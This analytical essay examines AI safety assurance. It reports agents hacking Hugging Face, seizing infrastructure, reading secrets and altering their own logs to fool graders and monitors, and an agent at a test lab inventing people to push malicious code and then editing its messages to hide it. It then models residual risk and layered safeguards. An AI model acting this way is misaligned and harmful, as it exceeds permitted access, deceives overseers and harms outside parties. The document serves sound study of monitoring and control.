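The agents' last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's data. By then, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to be connected to the hacking tests. Detection came too late to prevent the theft, but Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

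Investigating the attack was harder because commercial AI models refused to analyse the records. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

### Harm outside the developer's view

The most serious harm happened in another company's systems, which OpenAI's monitoring did not cover. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI learned its agents had breached Hugging Face only a week later, and judges its monitoring inadequate.

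Even the alert on 19 July was about other agents gaining control of OpenAI's own infrastructure, not about Hugging Face. Staff found Hugging Face passwords only when they looked through those agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its own response. If those agents had stayed within their sandbox on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what had happened.

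The response that day was also slow compared with the agents' actions. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine running their environment and created an administrator account.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behavior. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause rule may matter more than faster alerts. In June, staff got the alert in time but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to pause it if they were unsure.

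### Altered records

The incident also matters for AI control, because control arguments usually rely on monitors seeing what agents actually did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to make their records show a different command from the one they ran. At least 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7%, contained such alterations. Every alteration the investigators noticed was a small test, but they warn that more careful tampering would have been harder to find.

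OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered records that OpenAI gave to the investigators, unless the claim and the records concern different runs or logs. The agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people, but a false record can mislead both. The secrets that agents read on 19 July also included passwords for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

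The agents' written reasoning was more revealing. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign that the agents wanted to disguise it, and the agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. It is therefore fairly plausible that OpenAI's current reasoning monitor would have given more than a day's warning, though staff might still not have acted on it.

### Would production safeguards have prevented the attack?

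OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have made a large difference. Its two main pieces of evidence come from preliminary experiments after the incident. The first concerns auto-review, in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions and can block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

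For the second, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and surrounding software used in production than with the simpler prompts used in research.

These results don't show how the safeguards would have performed in July, because OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full hacking ability. The results may reassure customers, but the safeguards offer little protection in future tests of the same kind unless OpenAI finds a way to keep some of them on.

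OpenAI also knew what it was looking for, and it acknowledges that hindsight has improved its searches for this kind of conduct. A fair test would need records from attacks that the reviewer's designers had never seen. It would also need a false-alarm rate, which OpenAI doesn't give. Auto-review might have missed the early stages, too. Posting on the message board required no elevated permission, so the posts may never have reached the reviewer.

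A 100-fold reduction in the share of agents that attacked might still have left some attackers. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers made up 3.5% of them. Cutting that rate to 0.035% would leave seven attackers on average, and if agents acted independently, there would be a 99.9% chance of at least one. One can be enough, since a single agent found the first working passwords and posted them for the rest.

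But the agents did not act independently. Most joined an attack that others had begun, so a much lower rate early on might have stopped the message board from growing at all. The effect could be much better or worse than a comparison of single agents suggests.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed either result. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Forlini notes that the report leaves out the agents' prompt, which would help readers interpret a claim about the effect of changing prompts. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

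### Test runs at the UK AI Security Institute

A second case, two weeks later, involved agents with far fewer limits. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

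In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that it could measure what the models could do. The agents therefore did not have to escape. AISI had judged the risk of this setup acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

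Anomaly detection worked, but only three days after the unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The alert also depended on the agent using Tor, which it did to get around restrictions on another website. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

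The last line of defence was people outside AISI. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, but this rate of about 8% should not be generalized. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts misled agents into believing that the task had no permitted solution, though agents also exceeded their limits in some correctly configured runs.

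Experts disagree about what such cases mean. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses the human decisions behind them: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised methods. Mitchell is right that both sets of tests invited hacking, but safeguards around a hacking test have to work on agents that hack, so their failures matter whatever caused the agents' conduct.

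### The cases nobody has found

After July, developers began looking for earlier episodes. OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the incident. It also found that other models had occasionally learned to pass messages through improvised channels. Its timeline now starts on 20 April, when an agent first left a file in Artifactory, and includes an unrelated episode on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, in which agents used exposed passwords to set up a relay on Hugging Face.

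According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. AISI is auditing its own past evaluations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

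Such a list can include only cases that someone detected and made public. If *N* incidents occurred, then on average:

known incidents = *N* × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

If the two chances multiply to 80%, the 44 known cases imply about 55 in total; if they multiply to 5%, the total is 880. The list can't be used to choose between these totals because it includes only detected cases. A rising count is ambiguous too, since it could mean that agents are misbehaving more or that companies have started to search.

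Known cases may also have been easier to detect than unknown ones. The agents at OpenAI crashed a server, and the one at AISI used a conspicuous network. An agent that copied a few files over a permitted connection would be much less likely to appear in the record. Anomaly detection may therefore look more effective than it is, because the cases it is worst at detecting are missing from the record.

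Retrospective searches can correct some of this. If a later review finds 20 incidents and staff noticed only five of them at the time, live monitoring probably missed many others. But the review may miss the same kinds of incidents as the monitors, just as two teams listing routes can both miss the obscure ones. If an agent successfully altered its records, both the monitor and the review might find nothing wrong.

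The public record can also make safeguards look worse than they are, because nobody writes an incident report when a network control blocks an agent and the agent gives up. OpenAI's blocked connection on 9 July is public only because the same agent later succeeded by another route. To calculate how often the controls work, a developer would need to count both the attempts that were stopped and the ones that got through, and the published accounts don't include those counts.

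## How much assurance can a combination of safeguards give?

A company that combines limits, anomaly detection, outcome monitoring and control still needs to know how much risk remains. This residual risk has one part for the routes on the company's list and another for the routes missing from it:

residual risk ≤ (p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ) + u × f

Here p₁ is the chance that the AI system takes the first listed route in a given year, and f₁ is the chance that every safeguard then fails to stop it. The terms for the other listed routes follow the same pattern. In the last term, u is the chance that the system takes an unlisted route, and f is the chance that every general safeguard then fails.

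Suppose the water company lists three routes to a pump shutdown. The assistant has a 2% chance of trying each one in a year, and safeguards designed for these routes stop 99.9% of attempts. Together, the three routes add 3 × 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.006%, to the yearly chance of a shutdown. If there is also a 2% chance that the assistant tries an unlisted route, and the general safeguards stop 90% of such attempts, that route adds 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%. This is more than 30 times as much as the listed routes add, so further work on them would hardly reduce the total.

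An inability argument brings the listed part close to zero and assumes that u is close to zero as well. General safeguards make that assumption less demanding. If the company will accept a 0.01% annual risk from unlisted routes, the largest u it can tolerate depends on f:

| Chance that the general safeguards all fail (f) | Largest acceptable chance of an unlisted route (u) |
|---|---|
| 100% (no general safeguards) | 0.01% |
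| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 100% |

The company can ignore whether its list is complete only in the last row. In the other rows it still needs an estimate of u, and there is no reliable way to get one. Any assessment of overall risk, such as the Risk Reports that Anthropic's policy requires, therefore has to include a judgement about u, f, or both.

f is also an average over all the unlisted routes, weighted by how likely the system is to take each one. An AI system that searches for gaps will favour the routes that the safeguards handle worst, which pushes f up.

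### What tests can show about f

The rule of three converts a run of successful tests into an upper limit on the failure rate. If a safeguard passes all *n* tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. For 300 tests, the limit is about 1%, because a safeguard that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all.

Stronger claims need many more tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that works correctly 4,602 times in a row, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. The water company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

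These figures hold only if the tests are independent, each situation is as likely to come up in testing as in real use, and the testers recognise every failure. Unlisted routes can violate all three conditions.

Unlisted routes most clearly violate the assumption that tests represent real attempts, because testers can't choose a route that nobody has thought of. Suppose 90% of real attempts follow routes like those in the tests and 10% follow unlisted ones. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate on routes like those tested is probably below 1%, but the safeguards might fail every time on the unlisted ones. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

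Testers may also fail to recognise a harm they weren't looking for, and record the test as a success.

The 300 tests are not independent if they consist of 30 slight variations on each of ten routes. If a safeguard handles every variation of a route in the same way, the company has in effect run only ten tests. Ten tests without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 26%.

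A company can do better by asking a separate team to invent routes and keep them secret from the people who design the safeguards. The tests then measure how well the safeguards stop routes their designers did not foresee. If the team finds 60 quite different routes and the safeguards stop them all, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 5% on f. But the tests include only routes that the team thought of, and f may be higher for routes that neither team can imagine.

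### Layers that fail together

Companies usually hope to reduce f by adding layers. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the time. But if half of each layer's failures have a common cause that disables all three at once, they fail together just over 5% of the time.

| Number of layers, each failing 10% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if half of each layer's failures share a cause |
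|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

After the second layer, further layers with the same weakness add almost no protection. Even a shared cause behind only 1% of each layer's failures roughly doubles the chance that three layers fail together, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

A layer's independence can therefore matter more than its reliability. Suppose a company already has one layer that fails 10% of the time. If it adds a second layer that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first layer also fails, both will fail together 5% of the time. If it instead adds a layer that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, both will fail together only 2% of the time.

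*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, October 2025) applies this reasoning to AI alignment. It examines seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended and seven conditions under which such methods might fail. For example, a model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or its good behaviour in training might generalise in dangerous ways to new situations.

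Some pairs of methods share far more conditions than others. Training on human ratings and training on another AI system's ratings share five of the seven conditions. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, shares only one with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken concepts such as honesty. That condition is dangerous generalisation, which threatens six of the seven methods. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

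Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on current, inexpensive training methods is risky because those methods would tend to fail together. They cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of safety training, used in combination, failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model.

Their analysis is mostly theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. It identifies conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing, but two methods can share such a condition without failing on the same occasions. The overlaps therefore don't provide numbers for the calculation above. The list of seven conditions is also incomplete, so methods that appear independent may share an unidentified weakness.

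Dung and Mai left out monitoring and control, which they think could add useful protection because they differ so much from training methods. But safeguards outside the model can have common causes of failure too:

| Shared weakness | Safeguards it could disable together |
|---|---|
| One administrator account controls the network and the security tools | Permission limits and monitoring |
| Every monitor reads the same activity log | Anomaly detection, outcome monitoring and AI control |
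| One on-call team handles every alert | Every safeguard that needs a person to respond |

The agents in the Hugging Face incident exposed all three kinds of weakness when they took control of infrastructure, altered records and set off an alert that staff dismissed. An accident might trigger a shared weakness only 5% of the time, but an AI system that has found the weakness can exploit it on every attempt.

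Layers can also seem more independent than they are because a company estimated their failure rates from the same evidence. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, explain how nuclear analysts allow for this when they use the same data for several components. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the standard way to calculate a plant's accident risk.)

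Suppose one red team tests two layers, and each layer then seems equally likely to have a true failure rate of 1% or 19%, depending on how good the red team was. The average is 10% for each layer, and multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure rate of 1%. But both rates depend on the same red team, so they are either both 1% or both 19%, and the correct average is (0.01² + 0.19²) / 2, or 1.8%. For three layers, multiplying the averages gives less than a third of the true joint rate.

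### Doubt about the estimate itself

Even a careful estimate of f may be wrong. Bishop and colleagues show how to include this doubt with few assumptions. Suppose an expert believes that a safeguard fails on at most a fraction *y* of demands, a demand being an occasion when the safeguard has to work. The expert has doubt *x* about this, so their confidence is 1 − *x*. In the worst case consistent with these beliefs, the failure rate is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 100% if the expert is wrong:

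chance of failure on a demand ≤ (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

This result makes ambitious claims hard to support, because the bound on the chance of failure can't be lower than the doubt *x*. An expert who believes the rate is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 99.91% confidence in that belief to support even the much weaker claim of 1 in 1,000. With 99% confidence, the bound is about 1 in 100.

Bishop and colleagues consider this too conservative to be useful on its own, but tests without failures improve it quickly. The table gives their worst-case results for an expert who initially believes that a safeguard fails at most 0.05% of the time.

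| Clean tests | Worst-case failure rate, with 90% initial confidence | With 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

The first few tests help so much because they rule out the possibility that the safeguard always fails. But they rule this out only for the kinds of routes they represent, which don't include unlisted routes. A safeguard might pass a thousand tests on listed routes and still fail every time on an unlisted one. For unlisted routes, a cautious reviewer may therefore have to use the top row of the table, where the expert's confidence matters most.

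Reviewers have good reason not to set that confidence too high. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong thorough and expensive safety assessments can be. A reviewer who claims 99.91% confidence is claiming that fewer than one in a thousand such judgements would be wrong.

Simple safeguards can support stronger claims because an expert might reasonably believe that they have no faults at all. Without further assumptions, the worst-case rate in the table never falls below the expert's original 0.05%, even after a million clean tests. If the expert is 99% confident in the 0.05% limit and also 90% confident that the safeguard has no faults, the worst-case rate falls to about 0.003% after 1,000 clean tests. An engineer might reasonably have that confidence in a disconnected cable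 never carrying a command, but not in a classifier never making a mistake.

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor benefited from such a difference in the early 1990s. Its designers wanted the software that would shut the reactor down in an emergency to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the weaker requirement, and extensive tests after licensing showed with high confidence that the software met it.

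An AI developer could similarly accept a modest claim for a model that monitors agents and back the model up with a simple hardware limit. But Sizewell's engineers could define the demands on their system and generate representative tests, which a developer can't do for unlisted routes.

### How nuclear regulators treat the unknown part

American nuclear regulators don't try to calculate u × f. NUREG-1855, the guidance Drouin and colleagues wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about risks missing from an analysis. It distinguishes gaps that analysts know about from those they don't.

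If a plant is known to lack an earthquake analysis, its owner can add one, narrow the proposal so that the gap no longer matters, or show by a bounding calculation that even the worst credible outcome would have a negligible effect on the results. An AI developer can use bounding calculations too. If nobody has tested how an agent handles invoices in Finnish, the developer can assume that it pays every fraudulent one. With a $500 daily spending cap and a weekly check of the accounts, the loss would be at most $3,500.

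No calculation can cover a gap that nobody knows about, as Drouin and colleagues state. For such gaps, they rely on three of the five principles that the Commission applies to risk-based decisions. Defence in depth provides several layers of protection. Safety margins allow equipment to withstand more than engineers expect it to face. Performance monitoring checks what happens after a change, partly to guard against effects nobody anticipated.

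The other two principles are that the plant must meet current regulations and that the calculated risk must be acceptable. Because all five apply, a plant with a low calculated risk must still have layers and margins. AI developers could adopt the same rule and keep general safeguards in place even when tests suggest that a model can't complete any listed route.

This approach is sensible, but it doesn't show how much protection the layers and margins provide. Fukushima had several layers, and one flood disabled many of them. Nuclear regulators have decades of operating experience and a well-defined harm to prevent, the release of radioactive material. They can judge whether a margin is generous by comparing it with the pressures and temperatures that accidents produce. It is much less clear what a generous margin would be against an AI system whose abilities are still growing.

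### The RobotCorp case

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed public attempt to combine inability, physical limits and control in one argument. It describes a trial safety case, developed over 12 weeks, for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent, powered by Gemini 2.5, to write software for its robots.

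The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. That argument didn't apply, because a customer who buys access to the model doesn't get Google's internal oversight, and because RobotCorp also wanted to prevent much smaller harms.

Barrett and colleagues therefore wrote a new top-level claim, that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. They divided the permitted risk as follows:

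| Cause of harm | Maximum chance over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Every harm belongs to one of these categories, and a harm with several causes goes under the main one. Harm by an unlisted route therefore counts toward the budget, but the argument for its category still has to cover that route. The team developed only the scheming category and left the other two to separate safety cases. It also allocated the whole 1 in 40,000 to harm from the robots' software, leaving none for harm that a scheming agent might cause through RobotCorp's own computers, such as taking money to pay for computing power.

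Three lines of defence support the claim about the robots' software. According to the inability argument, the agent can't scheme well enough to sabotage the code. Code oversight is meant to catch any sabotage before it enters the product. Physical limits on the robots, which software can't override, are meant to prevent injury even if bad code gets through. These limits are the most general of the three because they work the same way whether the fault comes from sabotage, a mistake or a cause nobody has considered.

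The plan for code oversight assumes that the agent writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes. RobotCorp would block any code that doesn't correspond to an approved requirement, and run several different checking tools on computers that the agent can't alter. It would also analyse the agent's changes together, to find attacks that no single change reveals. Two people would review safety-related changes without first seeing the agent's explanation. If they confirmed scheming, the company would suspend the agent and withdraw its recent code.

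If the agent were certain to attempt harm and the three lines of defence failed independently, each could fail roughly 2.9% of the time, giving a combined failure rate of about 1 in 40,000 (0.029³). Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the inability argument because it has too many unresolved defeaters, and the other two defences could then each fail only 0.5% of the time. By the rule of three, showing this for code oversight would require it to catch every one of about 600 independent, representative sabotage attempts. Any weakness shared by code oversight and the physical limits would also have to cause failure less than once in 40,000 attempts.

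The case is far from showing any of this. RobotCorp has not set a target for how much sabotage its code checks should catch, and the team has not gathered evidence for the new controls. The case also lists a serious objection that remains open: different parts of code oversight might fail in the same way. For example, the checking tools might all miss the same faults, especially if the agent helped to write the tools. The team proposes to measure how much the tools' mistakes overlap, which would at least replace the assumption that they fail independently with evidence about known kinds of sabotage.

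Late in the project, the team also found gaps in its threat list when it compared the case with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations. The team had not considered that the agent might influence employees, improve the skills of a malicious one, or help an outsider gain access, and it ran out of time to deal with these routes. Code oversight would do little about an employee who leaks company secrets under the agent's influence, and the robots' physical limits would do nothing.

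Barrett and colleagues therefore changed the decision that the safety case addresses, from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay to develop the controls and collect the evidence. This is a sensible use of an unfinished safety case. It also shows how much work a customer has to do when a developer supplies a model without stating the conditions under which it is safe. The team recommends that AI developers state these conditions and the known ways the model can fail, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do.

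### Decisions before deployment

Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for AI start too late. Most rely on tests of a finished system. In aviation, engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. They begin by identifying hazards and trying to eliminate them. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, then document the risk that remains.

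This order of work affects both parts of u × f. If RobotCorp decides early to build robots too weak to injure anyone, it removes many routes to injury, including some that nobody has listed. A monitor added just before release leaves those routes open, so it has to catch any danger that arises from them.

The critique is strongest as an objection to relying on tests alone. It helps less with hazards that nobody has identified, because the process that Feakins and colleagues recommend also begins with a list of hazards. In their example, developers try to reduce the risk that a model helps someone make weapons, and they add a second kind of safety training when the first proves imperfect. The two kinds might well share weaknesses, as Dung and Mai warn, and a record of each step wouldn't reveal this.

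Someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In conventional safety engineering, a named risk owner makes and is responsible for this decision. British regulation generally requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues point out that a standard risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and that the severity would seem infinite if an AI system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They think the British principle eases this problem, because an owner may still deploy the system once the risk meets this standard.

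A British advisory group on nuclear software, set up after the licensing of Sizewell B, discussed adding a similar rule for confidence. Owners would have to make their risk estimates "as confident as reasonably practicable", as well as keep the risks low. Regulators had not adopted the idea when Bishop and colleagues described it in 2011. The rule would suit general AI safeguards well, because a developer could meet it by paying for independent searches for new routes or by testing whether its layers fail together, even if neither changed the estimate of f.
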